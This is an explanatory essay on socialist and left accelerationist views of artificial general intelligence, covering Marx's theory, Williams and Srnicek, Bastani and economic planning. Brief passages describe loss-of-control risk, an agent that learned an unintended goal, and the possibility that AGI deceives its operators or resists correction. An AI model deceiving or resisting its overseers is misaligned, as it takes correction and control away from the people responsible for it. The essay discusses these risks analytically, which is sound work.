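# Left Accelerationist and Marxist Positions on Artificial General Intelligence and Its Risks

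## The positions and the Marxist terms they rest on

Left accelerationism is the view that the left should take over advanced technology built under capitalism and redirect it instead of resisting it. It is one of several socialist positions, most of them drawing on Karl Marx (1818–1883), on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some socialists want AGI because it could end compulsory work. Others expect employers and states to use it against workers, and a smaller group accepts some AI researchers' warning that it could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans.

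Many people on the left distrust those who give that warning because some of them run the companies that build the systems. As the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explains in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, newcomers hear chief executives warn that their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. That judgement of the executives does not address the danger itself. It remains unclear whether Marxism's account of production and class supports its own position on AI risk, which a socialist could hold regardless of who gives the warning.

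### Forces, relations and fetters

Historical materialism is Marx's theory that the way people produce what they live on shapes the rest of society and drives social change over long periods. Marx summarized it in about a page in the 1859 Preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*.

A society's productive forces are the tools, machines, raw materials, knowledge and labour power (people's capacity to work) that it can use to produce things. Relations of production cover who owns and controls these forces, and on what terms others work with them. For example, a data centre, its chips and its engineers' skills are productive forces, while the company's legal ownership of the building and the engineers' employment contracts are relations of production.

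A person's class is their position in those relations. Capitalists own the means of production, while workers own little besides their labour power, which they sell for a wage. Surplus value is the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, and in Marx's theory it is the source of profit. If a worker adds value equal to a day's wage in the first four hours of an eight-hour shift, the other four hours yield surplus value for the employer.

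In the Preface, Marx argues that people enter, without choosing them, relations of production that suit the level their productive forces have reached. These relations form the economic structure on which law and politics rest. For a time they help the forces grow, but at some stage the forces come into conflict with the existing property relations, which turn into "fetters", and Marx expects an era of social revolution to begin. The usual illustration is the guild. A rule that capped the number of apprentices a master could take suited a town of hand weavers but obstructed anyone who wanted to fill a mill with machines and hired workers. Fettering can mean that the relations slow the growth of the forces or that they prevent the forces from being used well, an ambiguity that the philosopher G. A. Cohen later tried to clear up.

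In the same passage Marx claims that no social order ever gives way before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Applied to AI, this claim is in tension with the one about fetters. A reader who stresses the fetters will expect capitalism to stunt or waste AI and will want new owners soon, while one who stresses the other claim may decide that capitalism has to build AGI first and that slowing AGI down only delays socialism.

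Anyone worried about AI will have more difficulty with Marx's claim in the Preface that mankind "inevitably sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve". He reasons that a problem arises only once the material conditions for solving it exist or are forming. Marx makes no allowance there for a productive force that could kill the producers or escape their control, though such a problem might well arrive before its solution. A Marxist can reply that Marx was describing how economic systems succeed one another and was not promising anyone's survival. That is a fair reading, but it means the passage gives no reassurance about AI.

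The Preface also says little about who brings about the change. Marx mentions three great classes at the start (those of capital, landed property and wage labour), but the famous summary doesn't mention class struggle, only people who become conscious of the conflict "and fight it out". Marx and Friedrich Engels had given the task to the working class in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848. Workers' strength came largely from the fact that production could not go on without them, and AGI might change that.

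### AGI and three separate dangers

Researchers define AGI in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this standard into ten testable abilities, from general knowledge to long-term memory. The definition excludes physical skill and does not measure AGI by profits or jobs lost. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

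Marxists have good reason to distinguish AGI from Replacement AI. A system could pass every test for AGI while nurses and electricians still had work, so the grander claims about the end of wage labour require something close to Replacement AI. Superintelligence is a further step, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI that can do all AI research by itself could lead to superintelligence.

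Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term is slightly wider than "existential risk", which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses for threats to humanity's existence, lasting disempowerment and the irrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

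Left writers on AI often treat three different dangers as one. This is understandable, because to people who own no AI, all three can look like one powerful machine they have no say over.

One danger is misuse by owners or states, in which the AI does what its controllers want and what they want harms others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons under "malicious use". Marxists usually use "misuse" more broadly, to include cases such as an employer using software to speed up warehouse work, even though the employer may break no law and bear nobody any malice.

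Loss of control is a different kind of event, because the owners lose too. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what developers or users intended. In one small experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that nobody meant to teach it. Experts disagree sharply over whether anything like this could scale up to human extinction. They also disagree on how capable the machine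 must be. Some definitions collected in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Another risk is economic redundancy, in which employers no longer find most people's labour worth buying. This could happen without any malfunction. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists predict little effect on total employment, while others argue that wages and employment would fall a long way if AI outperformed people at nearly every task.

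Any of the three could occur alone. An AGI that a few firms owned and fully controlled could make most workers redundant, and a misaligned one could kill everyone, including its owners, at a time of full employment. The three therefore call for different remedies. Public ownership is directly relevant to misuse by private owners, but it is much less clear what it would do about a system that nobody controls.

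The dangers contribute to one another. Misuse could lead to loss of control if someone deliberately directed an AI to undermine it. Societies could also give up control passively, by handing so many decisions to AI that human oversight stops meaning much, even if no AI ever resisted them. Bengio and colleagues add that those who deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards when these are costly or slow to develop. A Marxist would naturally start from this last point, since it makes the danger depend on competition between firms as well as on the AI itself.

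### Left, right and "effective" accelerationism

The British critic Benjamin Noys recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that he coined the word accelerationism. *A Marxist heresy* (Cunningham, 2015) dates his first use of it to his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, though the word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*. Noys was criticising a line of French theory from the 1970s, above all Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who had suggested that the way out of capitalism was to push its dissolving force further. They had little interest in state planning, the traditional socialist answer.

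Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, kept the idea of accelerating capitalism but eventually dropped the aim of escaping it. In an essay that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted, Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other without limit. It grows in order to grow, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Land sees no purpose outside this process by which anyone could judge it, and in his version the replacement of people by machines is simply its outcome.

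In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back and that the left should repurpose what capitalism had built to develop technology without it. Cunningham points out that this argument draws on Marx's 1859 idea that relations of production become fetters on the productive forces, whereas the French writers had drawn on his 1848 description of capitalism, in which "all that is solid melts into air."

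In the 2017 essay, Land answers that a left accelerationism cannot last, because anything that reliably speeds society up will by its nature be capital. This argument rests on a definition of capital, which cannot settle the factual question of whether publicly owned laboratories could develop technology as fast as profit-seeking firms. Cunningham makes the stronger objection that speeding up and steering are different things, and that the manifesto really asks for steering. Left accelerationists do not want everything to go faster. Nor do they propose to make life under capitalism worse so that people revolt, which is another common meaning of "accelerationism".

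Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among technology workers and enthusiasts on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces its announcement to a May 2022 post by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends toward arrangements that capture more energy, that capitalism is a form of intelligence that does this well, and that regulation mostly hinders it. They look forward to a "technocapital singularity" and profess no particular allegiance to biological life.

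The notes credit Land and clearly resemble his work, but he describes only a process that amplifies itself, while they treat the growth of civilisation and the spread of consciousness to the stars as a cause worth serving. The physics does not support that step, because even if the universe did make some outcome more probable, that would be no reason to think the outcome good. Socialists also object that the notes discuss "civilisation" without mentioning classes, and so leave open who would own the machines in the meantime.

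Noys judges that left accelerationism has largely faded as a movement, while right-wing versions have persisted in e/acc and among far-right extremists who use the word for violence meant to cause social collapse. Few socialists now call themselves accelerationists, but the idea of repurposing survives.

### The main positions

Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) argues for abundance through automation. Leigh Phillips, a science journalist, defends productivism, the view that socialism needs continued growth of the productive forces. The philosopher Kohei Saito argues for ecosocialism, which holds that production must stay within ecological limits. His version calls for producing less. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff treat AI as an instrument that capital might one day use to do without human workers. In 2024, Garrison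 Lovely took seriously the risk that AI could cause human extinction in an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

Many on the left disagree with Lovely and see no route from today's AI to anything so powerful. Transformer quotes the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and finds a similar view in *The Nation* and *n+1*, with Senator Bernie Sanders as a prominent exception.

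| Position | What it expects of AGI | Is AGI welcome? | Who should act | Representative author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left accelerationists | Much less work, once profit no longer sets the direction of technology | Yes, under collective control | A loose alliance of unions, think tanks, media and movements | Williams and Srnicek |
| Luxury communists | Abundance so cheap that wage labour loses its point | Yes, warmly | A populist left that wins elections and expands public services | Bastani |
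| Productivists | Further growth of the productive forces, which markets direct badly | Yes, with public planning | Democratic states and organised labour | Phillips |
| Ecosocialists | Heavier use of energy and materials, and more dependence on large firms | Mostly not | Cooperatives, citizens' assemblies and local government | Saito |
| Theorists of AI as capital's weapon | Tighter control of workers, then production without them | Not under capitalism | Workers and social movements in open conflict with capital | Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff |
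| Socialists who accept extinction risk | Possible extinction, with competition between firms raising the odds | Not on present terms | Governments, under pressure from workers and the public | Lovely |
| Socialists and other left writers who reject it | No AGI from present methods; worse jobs and a financial crash | No; they see hype | Workers and critics who resist deployment and puncture the hype | Doctorow |

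The entries for Williams and Srnicek, Bastani, Phillips and Saito are extrapolations to AGI from their best-known arguments, which concern automation, growth or climate. The positions also overlap more than a table can show. Whether AGI could cause extinction depends on what machines will be able to do, and a productivist and an ecosocialist could agree on the answer while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The autocomplete argument doesn't settle this question, even if it is right about understanding. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system has a mind.

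## Left accelerationism and the plan to repurpose capitalist technology

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek open their manifesto, which Critical Legal Thinking published in May 2013, by warning that climate breakdown could eventually endanger the existence of the whole human population. They rank resource depletion, war and financial crisis somewhat below it. They also list automation, including that of "intellectual labour", as a sign that capitalism will soon be unable to maintain living standards in rich countries. They do not discuss whether the machines could be dangerous in themselves.

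### The argument of the manifesto

Williams and Srnicek credit capitalist competition with making firms adopt better technology. Like Marx, they call capitalism the most advanced economic system so far, and they think the left should keep its gains. But they claim that it has begun to constrain the productive forces, "or at least, direct them towards needlessly narrow ends". Firms fight over patents and sell small variations on the same gadgets, while people work as hard as ever, although the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that capitalism would cut work to three hours a day. Srnicek later gave renewable energy as another example in *Speed Trials*, a published conversation (Salemy, Srnicek and Williams, 2015). He said that solar and wind power were getting cheaper, but that profit interests led companies and governments to obstruct them.

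The words "or at least" matter for AI. It would be hard to argue in 2026 that capitalism is underfunding AI, but a technology can develop very fast and still serve narrow ends.

If firms have used technology narrowly, it may have capabilities that nobody has yet used. Williams and Srnicek call these "pre-adaptations", a term from evolutionary biology for traits that turn out to be useful for something new. They conclude that "the material platform of neoliberalism does not need to be destroyed" and can serve as a springboard to a different economy. They call this a "wager", and the rest of their programme depends on it. If the existing networks of finance, logistics and computing could only make profits, the left would gain little by taking them over.

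They also deny being techno-utopians. They want to advance technology because they think the left needs it to win social conflicts, but they say it is never sufficient. They therefore call for new institutions, starting with a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the group of intellectuals who prepared the ground for neoliberalism. They also want popular control of the media and a new form of class power that would unite scattered and insecure workers. Later the left would plan the economy using modelling and large-scale data analysis. They cite Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy by computer, and blame its failure on the political and technical limits of the time.

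In the manifesto, Williams and Srnicek call their goal mastery, and they define democracy by "collective self-mastery" rather than by votes or assemblies. They want a legitimate central authority alongside looser networks, so that people become slaves neither to a tyrannical centre nor to "a capricious emergent order beyond our control". They expect planners to estimate the likely range of outcomes, act, and adjust as they learn more, rather than calculate everything in advance. This is a sensible way to govern a complex economy, but it assumes that after a mistake someone can still correct it.

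### The Fragment on Machines

The hope that machines built for profit could free people from work goes back to the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), Marx's notebooks from 1857 and 1858.

Marx reasons that machinery reduces the labour time needed to make a given quantity of goods. As machines improve, output depends less on the hours people work and more on the science built into the equipment, so that general social knowledge, which he calls the "general intellect", becomes "a direct force of production". In a passage excerpted on the online archive For Work / Against Work, he adds that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time "ceases and must cease to be its measure". Production based on exchange value, meaning production for sale, then breaks down. Society could instead measure its wealth in disposable time, the hours left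 after necessary work is done. In the extract on the blog The General Intellect (2011), Marx quotes an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when its working day is six hours rather than twelve.

Capitalism creates this spare time, but workers don't necessarily get it. Suppose again that a worker needs four hours of an eight-hour shift to cover a day's wage, and that machines then halve the cost of everything workers live on. Two hours now cover the wage. The worker could go home after six hours and the employer would still get four hours of surplus labour. If the shift stays at eight hours, the employer gets six. Marx says that capital increases the surplus labour of the mass of people "by all the means of art and science". Repurposing looks plausible because the same machines could be used with either a six-hour or an eight-hour shift, and only the use of the saved hours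 would differ. Value theorists dispute whether production for exchange would collapse at the end of this process.

The Fragment supports accelerationism less than its fame suggests. *Marx against Marx* argues that the Fragment's main theme is fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment) and that its treatment of labour and value is narrow, productivist and out of step with most of Marx's thought. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea of the general intellect to an 1824 book by the utopian socialist William Thompson. Marx also found a warning in Thompson's book that knowledge can become a power hostile to workers once machines have separated it from them. Cunningham remarks that a reader would have to ignore many other passages of the *Grundrisse* to think Marx found any of this simple. The accelerationist argument could still be right, since it doesn't depend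 on Marx's agreement.

### Four demands that depend on one another

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Williams and Srnicek turned the manifesto into a programme. A critical review, The Pensive Quill's *technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016), lists its four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) and "the diminishment of the work ethic". The philosopher John Danaher explains in *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015) that, unusually, the two want the labour movement to embrace technological unemployment, which most people regard as a threat to labour.

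Each demand would cause problems on its own. Automation without a basic income leaves the people whom machines replace with nothing to live on. If people receive a basic income before their jobs can be automated, they may leave work that somebody still has to do. A shorter week spreads the remaining work around, but people on low hourly wages cannot afford it unless they have another source of income. The work ethic also has to weaken, because voters who believe that people must earn their living will resent paying anyone to be idle. In *Towards a Post-Work World*, slides for a talk at the London School of Economics, Srnicek (2017) framed this last demand positively, as "an ethic of play", and also specified a three-day weekend.

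The demands are also supposed to reinforce each other. People who can live without a job can refuse a bad one, so employers have to offer more, and the higher cost of labour gives them a reason to buy machines. *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic* (Gordon, 2021) quotes Williams and Srnicek, who call this link between basic income and automation a "positive feedback loop". Srnicek told Salemy that people who dismiss basic income as mere redistribution overlook this change in bargaining power. He conceded that it was too early for the policy, because a basic income introduced in 2015 would more likely have followed the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wanted it to replace the welfare state.

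Gordon, writing in the Marxist journal *New Proposals*, doubts that employers and banks would let the loop continue. They could respond with new kinds of credit and financial products, and a basic income would give them more consumers to sell to. Gordon also borrows the philosopher Martin Hägglund's objection that the wealth that pays for a basic income comes from wage labour done for profit, so the payment depends on the system it is meant to weaken. This is a serious problem early in the programme, when most production is still private. A state that owned the automated plants could distribute goods and services directly, but then public ownership would achieve much of what Williams and Srnicek expect from the basic income.

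### Separating a technology from its purpose

The plan assumes that people can separate a technology from the purposes firms developed it for. In some cases they can, since a solar panel can power a hospital as well as a casino. High-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second, is harder to repurpose. Its networks and mathematics might have other uses, but its speed is valuable mainly because it lets one trader beat another. Cunningham reports Noys's remark in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that left accelerationists treat such trading as a new extreme of speed but cannot bring themselves to endorse it.

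Cunningham thinks that accelerationists picture capital as a vampire feeding on technology that would flourish without it. He doubts that such a "clean" extraction of capital is possible, because technologies develop within capitalism and in response to its demands. He accepts that socialists would have to repurpose some of these technologies, and he does not claim that they are capitalist "through and through". Noys asks how anyone would tell which parts of the present could support a different society and which parts that society should abolish.

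Williams and Srnicek have part of an answer. They grant in the manifesto that existing platforms, the basic systems on which other activity runs, are biased towards capitalist relations, but they deny that the bias is permanent. Srnicek told Salemy that a platform's design builds in certain behaviours and desires but doesn't determine everything that results. Williams wanted the left to get more comfortable with designing such systems. This is a reasonable reply, but it means rebuilding existing systems rather than just taking them over. A public delivery service could use a warehouse system that sets the pace by tracking every worker's movements, but only after somebody had changed what it measures and rewards, and sometimes it would be cheaper to build a new one.

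A trained AI model is awkward to repurpose because training builds some of its purpose into it. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but training can also produce goals that nobody chose, as with the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. All of this remains when the model changes owners. Further training can alter a model, and socialists have tried something of the sort. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host recalls a Trotskyist website that charged about ten dollars a month for a chatbot based on its own articles. It is fairly easy to check whether such a chatbot gives Trotskyist answers, but far harder to find out what a much more capable system would do when its users were not watching. The new owners would have to find that out before they could say they had repurposed it.

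### Who would carry it out

Cunningham complains that left accelerationism "has no real agent of its own". Williams and Srnicek mention rebuilding class power, but he finds it unclear who is supposed to take over the technology, and when. He also finds their proposed left-wing Mont Pelerin Society rather technocratic in form, and as close to Henri de Saint-Simon as to Marx. Saint-Simon was a French thinker who wanted experts and industrialists to direct society.

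Gordon goes further and accuses left accelerationists of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines how society develops. This charge fits some passages of Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, which Gordon criticises in the same paper, better than it fits the manifesto. Gordon credits the manifesto with a "more sophisticated" account, in which technology and society change each other. But Gordon also asks how people the economy no longer needs could wrest technology from corporations, and Williams and Srnicek have more trouble answering this question. Automation removes workers from the places where they could stop production, so the plan may weaken the people who would have to carry it out.

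They would reply that a basic income and shorter hours build the missing power. Srnicek calls basic income a "bootstrapping mechanism", since winning it in one place strengthens workers for the next fight. This is somewhat circular, because workers need power to win the reform that is supposed to give them power, but the problem isn't fatal. Srnicek points out that governments also resisted votes for women and limits on the working week, and that movements won these before they had anything like full control of society. His answer to the charge of technocracy is weaker. He says that his critics confuse expertise with political authority. He admits that experts became a ruling class in the Soviet Union and China, and proposes to prevent a repeat "through a variety of mechanisms", but doesn't name any.

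Cunningham reports that Noys also objects to the idea of removing fetters. Marx wrote that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys argues that capitalism keeps moving by running into such barriers and breaking through them, so a movement that promises to unblock production may only be continuing what capitalism already does. Accelerationists have to show what would change apart from the pace. The best available answer is that different people would decide what production is for, which brings the argument back to steering.

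### From housework to the AI industry

Srnicek puts less faith in automation in his later books. *After Work* (2023), written with Helen Hester, is about cooking, cleaning and care in the home. Household machines made many tasks easier but did not reduce the total hours very much, partly because people came to expect cleaner homes and clothes. Hester and Srnicek therefore call for shared care, generous public facilities and more control over one's own time. According to the summary accompanying *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, Extrapolate's interview with Srnicek, the book's lesson is that freedom means transforming work and care, "not just adding gadgets". This corrects the demand for full automation, since machines were already used for housework and had not eliminated it.

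In *Silicon Empires* (2025), a book about the companies that own AI, Srnicek divides the industry into a "stack" of four layers, which Čerkez (2026) describes in the review *AI interregnum*. The bottom layer is hardware, where Nvidia holds up to 92% of the market for the graphics processors that do AI calculations. The next is infrastructure, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google share about 64% of the cloud market. The third layer, models, is less open than it looks. As many as 96 organisations released their own models in 2023, but smaller developers depend on money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI that year. The top layer, applications such as chatbots, is the most crowded and least stable.

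Srnicek distinguishes companies by how they try to profit from this structure. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy, extracting what Public Seminar (2026) calls "cloud rents" from as many users as it can. OpenAI follows a frontier strategy of building a leading general model that customers then adapt. Google is a conglomerate active at every layer, from its own chips to its search engine. Meta pursued an open strategy of releasing its models, although Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that its newest model was closed.

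The US government focuses on building the most advanced AI and protects its lead with trade restrictions, while the Chinese government focuses on spreading AI through its industries. Srnicek, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, thinks spreading AI this way may matter more in the long run, though Čerkez notes that the United States has better access to funding and advanced chips.

This makes the repurposing plan more concrete but also more difficult. A government that took over an AI laboratory might still have to rent computers from Amazon and buy chips from Nvidia, and the US government could cut off the supply to other countries. Srnicek's current proposals are correspondingly modest. He wants a shared stock of open models and tools that any country could use, rules that let people move their data between providers, and workplace struggles against monitoring used to train AI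 agents to replace staff. He doubts that protests will stop data centres, but they give local communities leverage to demand grid upgrades and stable electricity prices. He still hopes for shorter working hours, but little is left of the 2013 promise to reprogramme finance and logistics for a post-capitalist economy.

### What Srnicek says about AGI and extinction

He says little about either. None of the headings in the four chapters of *Silicon Empires* mentions AGI, safety or extinction. In the interview with Extrapolate, he discusses how beliefs about a fast or slow AGI "takeoff" influence American export controls, but his point is more about policymakers than about AGI.

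His clearest statement is a short passage in the 2026 interview with The Blockchain Socialist, where he says that fears of superhuman AI taking over the world rely on assumptions about AGI that are "not likely to hold in practice". He doesn't identify the assumptions, so it is unclear whether he doubts that such systems will be capable enough, that they will have dangerous goals, or something else. He admits that, for political and aesthetic reasons, the people associated with AI safety put him off the subject for a long time. Yet he finds it "incredibly possible" that AI could help create cyberweapons or bioweapons that threaten large groups of people and perhaps all of humanity. He wants international supervision and does not think the benevolence of executives like Anthropic's Dario Amodei is enough. He adds that this is not his area of research.

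Srnicek accepts that AI could threaten humanity through misuse but largely dismisses loss of control. Even the misuse risk causes problems for his programme. Open models are his main remedy for concentrated corporate power, but an open model that could help design a new virus would be available to everyone, and he says he has no easy answer to that. He also calls bans on AI "political non-starters" because rival companies and countries would never agree to them. The international supervision he considers essential would need agreement among the same rivals. They would have to give up less than under a ban, which may make agreement easier, but he concedes supervision is "so far off the table" at present.

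### If the technology cannot be steered

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by misaligned AI separately from takeover by the people who control superintelligence. Repurposing the technology would take it away from bad owners, but this helps only if the new owners can direct it.

Much of Williams and Srnicek's manifesto would still hold if AGI could not be repurposed. They broke with Land because he welcomed acceleration that nobody steers, whereas they valued it only when it was "navigational". A left accelerationist can therefore oppose building an AGI that nobody could control without giving up any principle. Such a system would literally be a "capricious emergent order beyond our control", although Williams and Srnicek used that phrase about political organisation.

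The manifesto's order of events, in which capitalism builds the platform and the left takes it over once it is strong enough, is harder to defend. A late takeover of a railway or power grid means more years of exploitation, but the infrastructure is still there. If a laboratory loses control of an AGI, there may be nothing left to take over. The left would therefore have to influence how companies develop AGI while the left was still weak, and the manifesto does not explain how. The method of acting, observing and adjusting also cannot repair a permanent loss of control.

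Williams and Srnicek also wrote that "we surely do not yet know what a modern technosocial body can do", and took this as a reason for hope. With AGI, the undiscovered capacities might include deceiving its operators or resisting correction. An accelerationist could reasonably accept the risk of unknown capacities in logistics software and refuse it in AGI, but would need a way to judge which systems are safe enough before anyone built them, which Williams and Srnicek do not offer.

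## Fully automated luxury communism, computer planning and the evidence on automation

Williams and Srnicek wanted the left to take over capitalist technology, but they did not claim to know all that it could do. Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, goes further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), predicting that technology will make so many goods so cheap that firms will struggle to sell them at a profit. Other socialists welcome AI because they hope computer planning can run an economy better than markets can. The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks people who expect full automation have misread the evidence on jobs.

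### From cheap information to luxury communism

Bastani's argument depends on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of something. A computer program may cost millions to write, but another copy costs almost nothing. As the student newspaper Exeposé (2019) explains, Bastani thinks information is overtaking land and labour as the main factor of production, so that large parts of the economy could run at roughly the cost of copying and pasting. The argument goes like this:

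1. Digital technology makes information almost free to copy.
2. Cheap information brings down the cost of labour, energy, raw materials, health care and food.
3. Competition pushes prices towards marginal cost, which leaves little profit.
4. Firms protect their profits by keeping plentiful things scarce, through patents, copyright and monopoly.
5. A socialist government removes these restrictions and provides the goods to everyone.

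The encyclopedia entry *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* lists the technologies Bastani relies on. Robots and AI would replace labour, solar power and batteries would supply energy, asteroids would supply minerals, gene editing would prevent disease, and fermentation and cultured cells would replace farm animals. Bastani calls the result "extreme supply". Solar panels are already very cheap, but nobody has mined an asteroid commercially. The Radical Philosophy review *Fully automated luxury barbarism* disputes that limitless renewable energy would solve the climate crisis while production keeps growing.

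Low marginal cost threatens profit. Suppose a studio spends $100 million on a film and can stream it to one more viewer for a cent. If rival firms could legally stream the same film, competition would push the price down to about a cent, and the studio would not recover the $100 million. Copyright lets it charge more. Bastani regards this as artificial scarcity, since the technology could supply everyone. A defender of copyright would reply that nobody would make the film without copyright, so a socialist who abolished it would need another way to pay for new films, drugs and AI models.

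Bastani goes further and claims that under natural abundance "production for profit begins to malfunction". UnHerd, a British website, counters that capitalism survived when light became almost free. In 1800, an hour of light as bright as a 100-watt bulb cost about $150 in today's money. Bastani could reply that electricity still costs something to generate, whereas a copied file costs practically nothing. This supports his argument for software but weakens it for food and minerals. AI is somewhere in between, because copying a trained model is cheap but every answer it produces uses chips and electricity. Software firms have also operated with near-zero marginal costs for decades by selling subscriptions and advertising, so cheap copying seems to change how firms make a profit more than it prevents them from making one.

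Engineers can lower costs, and competition can lower prices, without anyone adopting socialism. But changing patent law, funding research publicly and providing goods to people who cannot pay all require politics. Bastani accepts this, and in a passage quoted in Kristen Ghodsee's *Summer Reading*, he explains that Marx thought moving beyond capitalism required class struggle and working-class political power as well as new technologies. Bastani's main policy is universal basic services, meaning free or very cheap housing, transport, education, health care and internet access. Yet he says in Huck's *Could fully automated luxury communism ever work?* that his book is "effectively an observation" about technologies already developing, which makes the political change sound easier than it is.

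Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, accuse Bastani of letting corporations automate everything first and adding class struggle afterwards, as if the owners would design AI without regard to their own power. They also quote Joonas Martikainen, who says luxury communism resembles "an extreme case of the neoliberal hegemony that it claims to be fighting" because it concentrates on private enjoyment and leaves little room for democratic life. Bastani's plan, like Williams and Srnicek's, may weaken the workers who would have to carry it out, though it is unfair to call him indifferent to politics.

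### What Bastani has said about AI since 2025

In September 2025 Bastani debated Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist running for governor of California, at a London festival. Istvan (2025) recalls in *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI* that both expected automation to lead beyond capitalism but disagreed about when to give it up. Istvan wants to keep capitalism as long as possible because it rewards innovation. By his account, Bastani now considers it an obstacle and wants to dismantle it and replace private wealth with shared services.

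In 2026 Bastani interviewed the journalist Karen Hao for a second time about the AI industry. The programme note for the interview, Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life*, lists lost jobs, AI's use of resources and its "billionaire founders" as topics, a gloomier list than his 2019 book would suggest. In Novara Media's *Cory Doctorow on the Big AI Lie* (2026), Bastani's colleague Michael Walker asked Doctorow whether AI threatened life on Earth.

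The 2019 argument is little help with that question. It treats AI as a source of cheap labour and leaves out the possibility that the machines could do something nobody, including their owners, wanted.

Some American socialists who are angrier about the industry have similar hopes. *AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) describes Zhao Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto*, which denounces AI companies and then imagines machines freeing people from necessary work. Levi, who has proposed a working group on AI in the Democratic Socialists of America, doesn't think gradual reform or an alliance with established AI safety groups will be enough.

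### Can a computer plan an economy?

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not work out which projects made the best use of resources. A private firm choosing between building a railway and a power station can add up the prices of the steel, land and labour for each and compare the total with the expected revenue. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The planners can count tonnes of steel and hours of labour, but without a common unit they cannot tell which project wastes less.

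Friedrich Hayek, Mises's former student, added an argument about knowledge in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is unreliable. The people who have this knowledge often couldn't write it down. A price change lets others respond without learning the cause. For example, if a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, even if they have never heard of the mine.

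Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?* recounts the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully balanced and detailed plan for the next year. It also discusses the investment banker Victor Shvets, who thinks computing has caught up with the task and that state planning might soon deliver acceptable economic results, though at the expense of freedom.

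Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, had already made a socialist case for computers in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They answered Mises by using labour time as the common unit. A loaf of bread contains the baker's labour plus the labour in the flour, the oven and everything used to make those. If *l* lists the direct labour in each product and the table *A* records how much of each product goes into every other, the total labour times *v* satisfy *v* = *l* + *vA*. A computer can start with direct labour, add the labour in the inputs, then the labour in the inputs to those inputs, and stop when another round barely changes the answer. Most products use few of the others, so most entries in *A* are zero, which makes the calculation much shorter. Cockshott and Cottrell argued that the supercomputers of the early 1990s were fast enough to do it.

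Consumers would still choose what to buy. Shops would set prices that matched demand to supply, and planners would make more of any product that sold for more than its labour content. This is a reasonable answer to Mises, though labour time is a poor guide to the cost of scarce land or pollution. Hayek's objection is harder to answer. Sensors and networks can collect much more local information than a Soviet ministry could, but they cannot measure the cost of a method nobody has tried.

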